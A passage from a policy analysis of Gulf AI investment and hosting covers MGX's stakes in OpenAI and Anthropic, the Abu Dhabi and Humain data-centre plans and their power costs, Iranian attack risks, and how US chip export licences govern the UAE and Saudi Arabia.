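MGX's share of funding across the whole industry is also small. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures Ya Libnan cites from the data company Dealroom. If MGX had spent its entire $49 billion fund on them in those six months, it would have supplied 12% of that total. It spent much less, since the fund is also for infrastructure. Some of the fund's money also comes from outside the Gulf.

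Anthropic depends on Gulf investors least. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Together these come to 93% of everything it had ever raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, so it will need much more money, but it can now sell shares to anyone on the stock market. Amodei's fear of soft power was therefore more reasonable in 2025 than it is now.

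OpenAI was more exposed in the autumn of 2026, because it had postponed its own listing and investors were becoming more cautious about AI. Emirati funds discussed providing up to $10 billion of the new round, according to Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*. OpenAI later cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If the Emirati funds still provided $10 billion, that would be at least half the round. MGX contributed to the first $11 billion, which OpenAI received by 6 November, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), but nobody has published how much MGX contributed.

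Supplying even half of a funding round may not give an investor much influence. Suppose OpenAI could replace the Emirati money by lowering its valuation by 10%. To raise $20 billion, it would then have to sell 1.75% of itself instead of 1.57%, a difference worth about $2 billion. OpenAI should therefore refuse any request that would cost it more than that. The figure would be higher if the lower valuation drove other investors away, and it would have no clear limit if OpenAI could not replace the money at all.

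The UAE seems to have asked for fairly little. *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the UAE's investment might come with an agreement for OpenAI to take more computing capacity from the country. Abu Dhabi signed its agreements to use OpenAI's models in the same week as the money arrived. If these were conditions of the investment, the UAE used its influence to get a customer for its computing capacity and good service from OpenAI, not model parameters or training methods. It might have asked for those privately, but OpenAI could hardly have agreed without permission from Washington.

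Saudi Arabia has less to bargain with than the UAE. Humain's known share of xAI's funding round was larger than MGX's likely share of Anthropic's round in May. But xAI is now part of a listed company that raised $85.7 billion from the public in June, and Musk does not need Humain's votes. To gain influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, Saudi Arabia would have to offer enough new money to matter to them. Most of PIF's assets are tied up in domestic investments, and Humain is still looking for money to build its own data centres.

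## Whether hosting can deliver what the Gulf wants from it

Humain is still looking for money because most of the data centres it has promised have not been built. Abu Dhabi is further along, but its 5 GW campus is also mostly a plan. The benefits either state can get from hosting depend on how much of this capacity gets built, and on who will rent data centres within range of Iranian drones.

### What exists in December 2026

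News reports often confuse three figures for the Abu Dhabi project. The whole campus has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Stargate UAE should open with 200 megawatts (MW) and add the rest later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's original announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described the event as breaking ground on the full 1 GW. The other 4 GW are still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an analysis by the consultant Andrea Zanon.

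Work on the first 200 MW has gone quickly. The contractor said in Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* that the building structures were up by February 2026. In August, Greg Jasmin, the chief commercial officer of G42's data-centre company Khazna, said that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and that Khazna would hand over capacity in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). An earlier promotional article, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), gave the third quarter, so the date may have slipped a little. In late October Zanon found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and nobody seems to have announced since then that it is running. Even after a handover, the tenant may still have to install and test its machines.

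Khazna's ordinary data centres matter more today. Jasmin counted about 300 MW in operation in the UAE and almost 370 MW under construction or in testing, which probably includes the first part of Stargate UAE. He expected almost 700 MW to be operating by autumn 2027.

Most of the figures Humain has made public are targets. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 MW of computing, or about 27,000 chips, in two stages. The National reports that the second, larger stage still depends on final agreements. Humain also wants 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM. The Nvidia deal would provide only about 5% of that, though Humain also buys chips from AMD and Qualcomm.

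| Project | Size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Khazna's existing data centres in the UAE | About 300 MW | Operating in August 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | Buildings enclosed, handover due in 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | No firm completion date |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | On paper |
| Humain's Blackwell chips | 14 MW, about 6,000 chips | Installation due to start in late 2026 |
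| Humain's Vera Rubin chips | 70 MW, about 21,000 chips | Planned from mid-2027 |
| Humain and DataVolt's site at Oxagon, in Neom | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction |
| Humain's total | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Target |

### The $30 billion figure

Published costs per gigawatt for the Abu Dhabi project differ by a factor of about five. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the campus would cost more than $30 billion. Cabral applies that figure to the full 5 GW and notes that the estimate in spring 2025 was around $20 billion. But Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1 GW cluster alone.

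Reuters appears to be right, judging by the price of chips. Humain's order works out at 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1 GW would power roughly 300,000 to 430,000 chips. At an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, they would cost $15–21 billion, excluding buildings and electrical equipment. The chips for 5 GW would cost $75–107 billion. Al Olama's figure could cover the whole campus only if it excluded the chips.

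### Power for 200 megawatts

Computers that draw 200 MW all year use

200 MW × 8,760 hours = 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Cooling and other losses add to the power needed for computing. Total power averages 1.8 times computing power in the region, but the ratio might be 1.3 at a new site with liquid cooling. National electricity demand was about 173 TWh in 2025, according to The National, citing the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Data centres used about 3 TWh of that.

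| Computers | Without cooling | At a ratio of 1.3 | At a ratio of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 1.75 TWh (1.0% of UAE demand) | 2.3 TWh (1.3%) | 3.2 TWh (1.8%) |
| 1 GW | 8.8 TWh (5%) | 11.4 TWh (7%) | 15.8 TWh (9%) |
| 5 GW | 43.8 TWh (25%) | 56.9 TWh (33%) | 78.8 TWh (46%) |

The first 200 MW would therefore nearly double the electricity that the country's data centres use, but would barely affect the national total. Zanon says the full 5 GW campus would raise national consumption by a quarter, which is correct only if the 5 GW already includes cooling. All these figures assume that the computers run at full load, which they rarely do.

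The UAE is building enough new power supply for the first gigawatt of the campus. The state energy companies Masdar and Ewec are combining 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to provide 1 GW day and night from 2027, at a cost of $6.1 billion. Taqa and Ewec are also building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. If no other customer takes their output, the two plants would together cover the 1.3–1.8 GW that Stargate UAE needs, but not the rest of the campus.

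The solar project gives a better idea of the price of Gulf power than the 1.1 cents at Najran in Saudi Arabia. Spread over 25 years at an assumed interest rate of 6%, its construction cost alone comes to about 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, five times the Najran price. That is reasonable for clean power around the clock, but it is unlikely to draw a tenant to the Gulf. At that price and a ratio of 1.3, electricity for 1 GW costs about $0.6 billion a year, while the chips lose $3–4 billion in value each year if they last five years.

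Getting power quickly is worth more. Projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the American grid, and an expensive cluster earns nothing until it has power. In the UAE, state companies plan the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together. However, the UAE does not let companies sign their own contracts for renewable power, which is a drawback for tenants with climate targets.

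### Who rents the machines

OpenAI is the best-known intended tenant of Stargate UAE. Khazna says it has leased out the rest of the capacity it is building. Microsoft plans to spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE between 2026 and 2029, a commitment it made before the war.

Humain's tenants are newer and less certain. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon from the last quarter of 2027. An unnamed American customer is due to get 50 MW of the Nvidia order, and Cohere expects at least 50 MW. If the three amounts don't overlap, they total 150 MW, or 9% of the capacity Humain wants in 2027. That total excludes a 500 MW site that Humain and xAI announced in November 2025, before SpaceX absorbed xAI.

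None of the tenants seems to publish how it will divide its computing between training and inference. Backers of the UAE project mostly describe inference. According to Reuters, Larry Ellison of Oracle said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In Khaleej Times, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the full 5 GW campus could "serve roughly half the world's population". Both men were promoting the project, but neither claim depends on training models there. In Saudi Arabia, Cohere intends to develop its next models on its cluster, while Nebius will re-rent its machines to customers who may use them for training or inference.

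If most of the hosts' rent does come from inference, a cap on training would cost them fairly little at first. A limit on new chips would affect much more, including at least 4.8 of the 5 GW in Abu Dhabi and nearly all of Humain's target.

Some of the rent may also start out as Gulf money. Regional funds were reportedly discussing an investment in OpenAI as it signed its Abu Dhabi agreements (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Suppose MGX invests $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends it on computing in the UAE. The UAE gets the money back, less the cost of providing the computing, and MGX keeps the shares, so the UAE has in effect paid for them with computing power. That may be a good bargain, but if OpenAI got into trouble, the UAE would lose a tenant and much of the value of its shares at once.

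### Income and jobs

A host that owns only the building earns a modest rent. At an assumed $150 per kilowatt per month, 1 GW brings in $1.8 billion a year before loan payments and running costs. The full Abu Dhabi campus would earn $9 billion a year, or about 1.6% of the UAE's GDP. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic alone exceeded two years of that rent. Humain's 3 GW would earn $5.4 billion a year, whereas Saudi oil exports brought in more than $200 billion in 2024.

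Owning the chips as well could bring in much more. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, which is probably low for newer chips, a gigawatt of 300,000 chips in constant use would gross $7.9 billion a year, and five gigawatts about $39 billion, or 7% of the UAE's output. But the owner would have to spend at least $75 billion on chips that might be worth little after five years, and would lose heavily if the tenants left early. So hosting could become a significant industry for the UAE if its companies own the chips and keep them in use. It is unlikely to replace oil for Saudi Arabia, which has a larger economy and is starting later.

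Hosting will not employ many people either. Jasmin says Khazna's operations team has more than 230 specialists for over 30 data centres, which is fewer than one per megawatt. At the same ratio, a 5 GW campus would need just under 4,000. Security guards and outside contractors would add to that number, but larger sites usually need fewer people per megawatt. Construction employs more people, but only for a few years.

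Local suppliers may do better. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) reports that Strataphy, a Saudi company that uses the ground's stable temperature to cool buildings, had no data-centre clients at the end of 2025 and expects them to make up over 85% of its clients by the end of 2027. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, expects the larger gains to come from new businesses that use the computing. He compares the present to the early internet, when people focused on servers and cables rather than the companies that would later use them. But the host country would not necessarily get these gains, because businesses can use computing in other countries. A start-up in Dubai can already rent machines in Virginia, and one in Nairobi could use machines in Abu Dhabi without creating a job there. Local computing helps most where the law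 requires data to stay in the country, or where the government subsidises the price.

### Paying for Humain

At Alexander's figure of $10–20 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 1.7 GW would cost $17–34 billion. Aramco's cash, the infrastructure fund's support and the planned data-centre fund total $6.3 billion, or 19–37% of that cost, and only Aramco's contribution is firm. The October order for 27,000 chips alone would cost about $1.35 billion at the price assumed above, more than half of Aramco's contribution.

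Aramco's purchase helps Humain by giving it an investor that is also a customer. But Aramco's dividends support the Saudi budget, which low oil prices were already straining before the war. Aramco cannot pay the treasury the money it puts into Humain, so the purchase shifts the pressure on the state's finances more than it relieves it.

This probably explains why Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, wants to rely less on shareholders and more on outside lenders. The infrastructure company DataVolt will own and operate the Oxagon site, so it will presumably carry much of the construction debt. If a tenant withdrew, DataVolt would still owe its lenders. A tighter budget makes Humain more dependent on tenants whose contracts satisfy lenders, and therefore on hosting.

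### The attacks

In early March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters. Khazna says its data centres kept running throughout.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its construction site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The base may help defend the data centre, but it also attracts attacks to the area.

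The danger continued after the 14-point deal signed on 17 June, because hostilities between the United States and Iran escalated again. On 10 October the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's international airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. Saudi Arabia then postponed its main investment conference, the Future Investment Initiative, from late October to 2027. Amin had planned to speak there. Also in October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the conflict resumed.

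Abu Dhabi is changing its plans in response. Four of Reuters' six unnamed sources said that the 5 GW project would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and duplicate power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review, which is compatible with the sources' account.

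Spreading the campus out makes it harder to destroy but more expensive to run, because each site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Large training runs also work best when the chips are close together, so a scattered campus would suit inference better than training. The war may therefore have made the UAE less useful for frontier training, but not much less useful for running finished models.

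Data centres also depend on substations, cable routes and undersea links, and Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, wants these protected too, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Undersea cables matter especially to a host that wants to export computing. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that breaks in four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Similar breaks could cut off an undamaged data centre in Abu Dhabi from many of its foreign users.

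### Customers, insurers and a threatened tax

Foreign companies do not seem to have left so far. Jasmin says "everybody was concerned" during the war and that customers asked whether Khazna was still building. Since then, OpenAI has signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Humain announced the Nebius and Nvidia deals within weeks of the airport attack. But Nebius has signed only a preliminary framework and most of the Nvidia deal awaits final terms, so these companies can still withdraw at little cost. The better test will be whether they sign binding contracts in 2027.

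There seem to be no public figures on how the war has affected insurance for Gulf data centres. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners must buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. If that cover cost 1% of the insured value, the owner of a $30 billion cluster would pay $300 million a year. This is about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour the cluster uses, enough to cancel a large advantage in electricity prices. The government could insure the sites itself, but it would then be subsidising its tenants.

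President Trump added another risk on 20 November, when he said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He gave no rate or date, admitted that he had not yet told his officials, and mentioned a proposed data centre in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise take the data centres (AP, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) values the region's planned data centres at $153 billion.

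The effect may depend heavily on how the tax is worded. A tax on American companies that build abroad might not apply to the tenants of Stargate UAE or the Oxagon site, because G42 is building the first and DataVolt will own the second. But a tax on American companies that rent computing abroad would damage both states' business. Trump may also do nothing, since he has backed the Abu Dhabi campus from the start.

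### Would danger push the Gulf towards its own AI?

The attacks and the tax threat might drive foreign tenants away and leave the Gulf states to rely on themselves. The National suggests that the tax could speed up home-grown AI in both countries, but its evidence is mostly about local suppliers and control of data. Strataphy, for example, could sell more cooling systems without anyone in the Gulf training a better model. Eric Leandri of Aleria, whose business is sovereign AI, told the newspaper that the Gulf "does not need to recreate the entire global technology ecosystem independently".

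Physical danger is a poor reason to switch from hosting AI to developing it. An Emirati laboratory's cluster would be within range of the same drones, need the same American chips, and have no foreign tenant whose government might help defend it. Political danger is a better reason, because a state that loses its tenants through an American decision has seen the risk of depending on America.

CSIS argued shortly before the war that computing would bind Washington to the Gulf much as oil had. The war only partly supports this. American-operated data centres did not deter Iran, which seems to have attacked them partly because they were American. But both states responded by trying to attract more American business. In a speech in May, Otaiba said that the UAE was not hedging and promised that it would "harden what needs hardening". The UAE's main long-range missile defences, Patriot and THAAD,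 are American, so protecting the sites is likely to deepen its reliance on the United States.

The evidence so far suggests that danger keeps both states as hosts. This is clearer for Saudi Arabia, which needs its tenants' contracts to borrow. The UAE has more room to change course. It can afford to keep a building without a tenant, and its plan to put military data inside mountains suggests it wants some protected computing for itself. If each chip used as much power as those in Humain's order, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold 60,000 to 86,000 chips, at least 18 times as many as the cluster that trained K2-V2. If OpenAI gave up that space, Abu Dhabi could look for another tenant or ask Washington to let Emirati laboratories use it. Its choice would be better evidence of its aims than anything it has built so far.

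## What Washington controls through chip licences

Abu Dhabi might need American permission to hand those machines to an Emirati laboratory, because US export law still applies to an advanced chip after its sale. It also determines how many chips each state can buy. Washington has rewritten the rules for the Gulf several times since 2023. Most of the changes since 2025 have favoured the UAE, but a later administration could undo them just as quickly.

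### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800 and also cover some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia has its best chips made in Taiwan, but the controls still apply because the factories use American technology.

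The seller applies for the licence and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. The buyer usually promises to keep the chips at a stated site and not to pass them on, and officials may visit to check. If the buyer breaks these promises, BIS can revoke the licence, bar the company from buying American technology, and fine it up to twice the value of the sale. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the fine on an order of 35,000 chips could reach $3.5 billion. A fine is hard to collect from a company that keeps its assets outside the United States, so the threat of losing future chips probably matters more.

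### From 2023 to the first approvals

Washington began requiring licences for chip exports to the Gulf in 2023. Nvidia disclosed in August that the requirement now covered some Middle Eastern countries, and an October rule extended it to dozens of states, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials feared that chips sold there would reach China.

Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024 offered a way around this distrust, because an American company with a great deal to lose in Washington was vouching for an Emirati one. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security, export controls and checks on customers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft benefited before G42 did. It later said that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that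 in September 2025 it had received approval for the equivalent of another 60,400.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It created worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and the first controls on the weights of closed AI models, with compliance due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The weight controls applied to models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The UAE and Saudi Arabia fell into a middle tier of countries, each with a basic allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though approved operators could import more. Neither state has since faced a restriction as close to a numerical limit on national computing power.

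The limit never took effect. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Two days later, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed a framework for technology cooperation. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. Press reports at the time described a plan for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

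The actual approvals were much smaller. In November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed their own AI partnership, and Washington authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). At the power per chip in Humain's latest order, 35,000 chips need about 82 MW, less than 3% of the capacity Humain wants by 2030.

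But 35,000 chips is a lot for training. If each does two and a half times the work of an H100, they could match the estimated computation used to train Grok 4 in about five and a half months. They would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling in eight hours. The approvals therefore kept hosting small but still allowed either state enough computing power for a serious attempt at a frontier model. Delivery was slow, and only a first batch had reached the UAE by July 2026.

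### The UAE's list

In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from a list of states that raise concerns about missile technology (Country Group D:4) to a group of close partners (A:5). This would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted named recipients. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are among those named, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

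| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Until 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
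| Others, such as ADNOC | Yes | Case by case |

The rule sets no maximum quantity for any of them, so an Emirati ministry may import as many American AI chips as it can obtain. It isn't clear whether TII, the laboratory that makes Falcon and belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, counts as a government agency. If it does, Washington has already agreed to let it import unlimited chips. MBZUAI may be a grantee, in which case it would need a licence. American controls on dangerous end uses still apply to everyone.

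G42's exemption is less secure. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that G42 and Core42 could keep their status without a new application if they "become US companies", but that the rule does not define this phrase. A company can ask to join the list or stay on it, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The process is quick, but it leaves the decision to a few political appointees and does not require the Defense or Energy Departments to agree.

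In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the new status partly by citing the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Abu Dhabi therefore obtained the exemptions partly by offering help and investment that Washington wanted, and it could threaten to withhold both if Washington revoked the exemptions.

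### Saudi Arabia's licences

Saudi Arabia has no such list. It was in group D:4 when the controls began and still appears to be there, so Humain depends on individual approvals. The difference also affects American companies. Amazon can bring chips into Abu Dhabi without a licence but would presumably need one for Riyadh. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states, but Washington does not yet appear to have done so for Saudi Arabia.

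In its next large approval, Washington agreed on 23 November 2026 to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's state AI company and 200,000 for American companies' data centres there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's state company may receive nearly three times as many chips as Humain's 2025 approval allowed, though Humain may get more by 2028.

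The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, the State Department's group for securing the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. It signed the group's declaration in January 2026, a few days after Qatar, but Saudi Arabia had not signed by early 2026. Membership is a sign of political favour but does not replace a licence, since Qatar still needed its chip deal ten months after joining.

### Chinese customers

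On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It also restricts the use of American chips in foreign data centres. A data centre needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control applies even if the chips arrived for another purpose and the operator only later took on Chinese customers. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

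Data centres also have to know who their customers are. If a data centre can't or won't tell its supplier how it checks them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also reads the rule as covering customers from any country if they train models for a Chinese company.

This will probably affect Saudi Arabia more than the UAE. If MiniMax trained Humain's next Arabic model on American chips in the kingdom, Humain would need permission for anything above the threshold. The cloud region that BytePlus and Mobily plan in Riyadh could also exceed the threshold, since even 8 MW, the lower estimate, would power several thousand H100s. The partners could use Chinese chips instead.

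The rule may not survive in court. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority to regulate such sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But a Gulf company would probably comply anyway, because BIS could refuse its next licence even if the company won its case.

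### What each state has promised

| Agreement or rule | Known conditions | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurances, 2024 | Security, export controls, customer checks | No, only descriptions |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Matching investment, protection against diversion | A joint statement, but not the detailed terms |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting | Only the announcement |
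| UAE rule, July 2026 | Named recipients, an expiry date for G42 and Core42 | Yes |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Limits on computing for Chinese companies | Yes |

Licensing records are normally confidential. The Qatar announcement gives some idea of what Humain's and G42's licences contain, because the Commerce Department describes Qatar's security requirements as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. Qatar's requirements cover physical access, remote access and the identity of customers, and BIS will monitor compliance continuously.

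It is unclear whether a current licence requires G42 to avoid Chinese hardware such as the Huawei chips it removed. No public text contains a promise from Humain to avoid such hardware. The promise of matching investment also seems specific to the UAE, although Saudi Arabia has made large general pledges to invest in the United States. Matching suits Abu Dhabi fairly well, since MGX already wanted American data centres and keeps what it buys. If Washington asked the same of Riyadh, Humain's owners would have to fund investments in the United States while Humain was still raising money at home.

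### How quickly a refusal would hurt

If Washington stopped issuing licences, the chips already in the Gulf would keep working. BIS has also been reluctant to shut down installed machines. Its May guidance (BIS, 2026) did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using certain chips they already held. Under the November rule, however, an operator now needs permission to turn installed chips over to Chinese customers.

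Most of the capacity the two states have planned still has no chips, so if Washington refused licences, most of the expansion would stop at once. Tenants who wanted the newest chips would start to leave as their contracts ended. Chinese chips could replace some of the missing supply, but probably not much of it soon.

A training programme would fall behind more slowly. Suppose that a state's chips are of mixed ages and last five years, and that the leading companies triple their computing power every year. After two years without deliveries, the state would still have 60% of its chips, but its computing power relative to the leaders would have fallen to a fifteenth of its original level. It could keep running its ministries on existing machines but would be very unlikely to catch up.

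The same refusal would have much less effect if a restraint agreement had stopped the leaders, because the state's relative position would fall only to 60%. If the computation needed for a given capability also kept falling threefold a year, the state's remaining chips could do more than five times the work the original stock once did. Chip licences therefore work well to keep the Gulf behind while the frontier is moving, but would do little to keep it from approaching a frontier that has stopped. Before the Gulf's large orders arrive, an agreement that relied on licences would need to settle who may hold chips. American leverage is probably near its peak in 2026, because both states have large plans but have received few chips so far.

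If Washington refused licences, Nvidia would lose sales and OpenAI would lose a site. Washington would also risk losing the Emirati investment and military cooperation that BIS used to justify the exemptions. Officials are therefore more likely to delay licences or attach conditions than to refuse them outright.

### Are the Gulf states already under a restraint?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can't build a frontier-scale cluster without American chips, and Washington decides how many they get. One could argue that this already amounts to an informal restraint agreement. If so, a formal agreement would impose few limits on them that Washington can't already impose.

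Both states largely depend on Washington for chips, but the published licence conditions do not forbid either to train a frontier model. They restrict who receives the chips, how the owner secures them and whether Chinese companies use them. Under these conditions, G42 could legally use all its chips for the largest training run it could manage, and so could the Emirati armed forces. The unpublished licences may be stricter. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, which are now gone, would have applied to American models sent abroad.

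American licensing also doesn't follow a consistent policy of keeping computing power scarce. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved nearly 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. That is 25 times Humain's allowance, although the total included older models such as Nvidia's H200 and it is unclear how many of the chips Chinese buyers received.

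The arrangement is better described as permission that Washington can withdraw than as a restraint agreement. Like a restraint agreement, it lets an outside government block a large project. But the United States accepts no limit in return, neither Gulf state has a right to appeal, and the aim is to keep technology from China, not to keep AI below a dangerous level. Washington could turn it into a real restraint by adding a cap on training runs to the conditions. This would be easier with Saudi Arabia, since Humain needs individual approvals. For the UAE, BIS would have to amend the list or find another legal basis.

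A government that wants only to host frontier AI may find this tolerable, because its business depends on American companies anyway. The present terms are surprisingly generous to a government that may want to develop a frontier model later, because they leave that option open, at least on paper. But Washington can close it at any time.

### The Trump family's crypto company

The UAE's exemptions may depend partly on one president. MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in USD1, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer is World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin's issuer keeps the dollars that buyers pay and earns interest on them. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens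 remained in circulation.

Press reports in early 2026 said that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, a few days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty denied any connection with chip policy, and Trump said his sons handled the business.

The decisions do not show whether the payments influenced them. Humain, which has no known stake in World Liberty, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, and the UAE's military help and investments are reason enough for Washington to favour the UAE. But the July rule singles out MGX for favourable review without a stated reason. Qatar's larger approval is an imperfect comparison because a Qatari state company has a deal for a Trump-branded golf resort.

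The suspicion matters even if it is wrong. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. A later president who wanted to distance himself from Trump could present a tougher line on the UAE as cleaning up corruption. Sheikh Tahnoon's reported purchase may therefore have helped the UAE get access to chips but made that access less secure. Saudi Arabia has a weaker legal position but is less exposed to this scandal.

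### The new Congress

Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. The senior Democrat on a committee normally becomes its chair, so Warren would probably lead the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee can also publish confidential licensing records, as the Republican Brian Mast did for China in November. His Democratic successor could do the same for G42 and Humain, which might show what the two companies promised.

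Congress would find it harder to cancel the approvals, because Trump could veto a bill and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed also lapse in January. Most of the recent pressure for tighter controls, which comes from both parties, has concerned China. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Mast's committee asked the head of BIS to appear at a hearing in early December, amid questions about whether Nvidia and the administration had done enough to follow the export rules on China.

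G42's exemption expires about three months after the new Congress meets. BIS can extend it by notice, without a vote, but G42 may first have to answer questions about its owners and its history with China. The administration is also divided on chip policy. BIS (2026) said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

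The larger risk comes in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. BIS issued the UAE rule without public comment, as export law allows, and put it into effect four days before publishing it. The next president could remove the UAE's exemptions in the same way. Most of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could be running by then, but much of the remaining 4 GW would probably still need chips.

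## Whether hosted computing power could be turned to the host's own use

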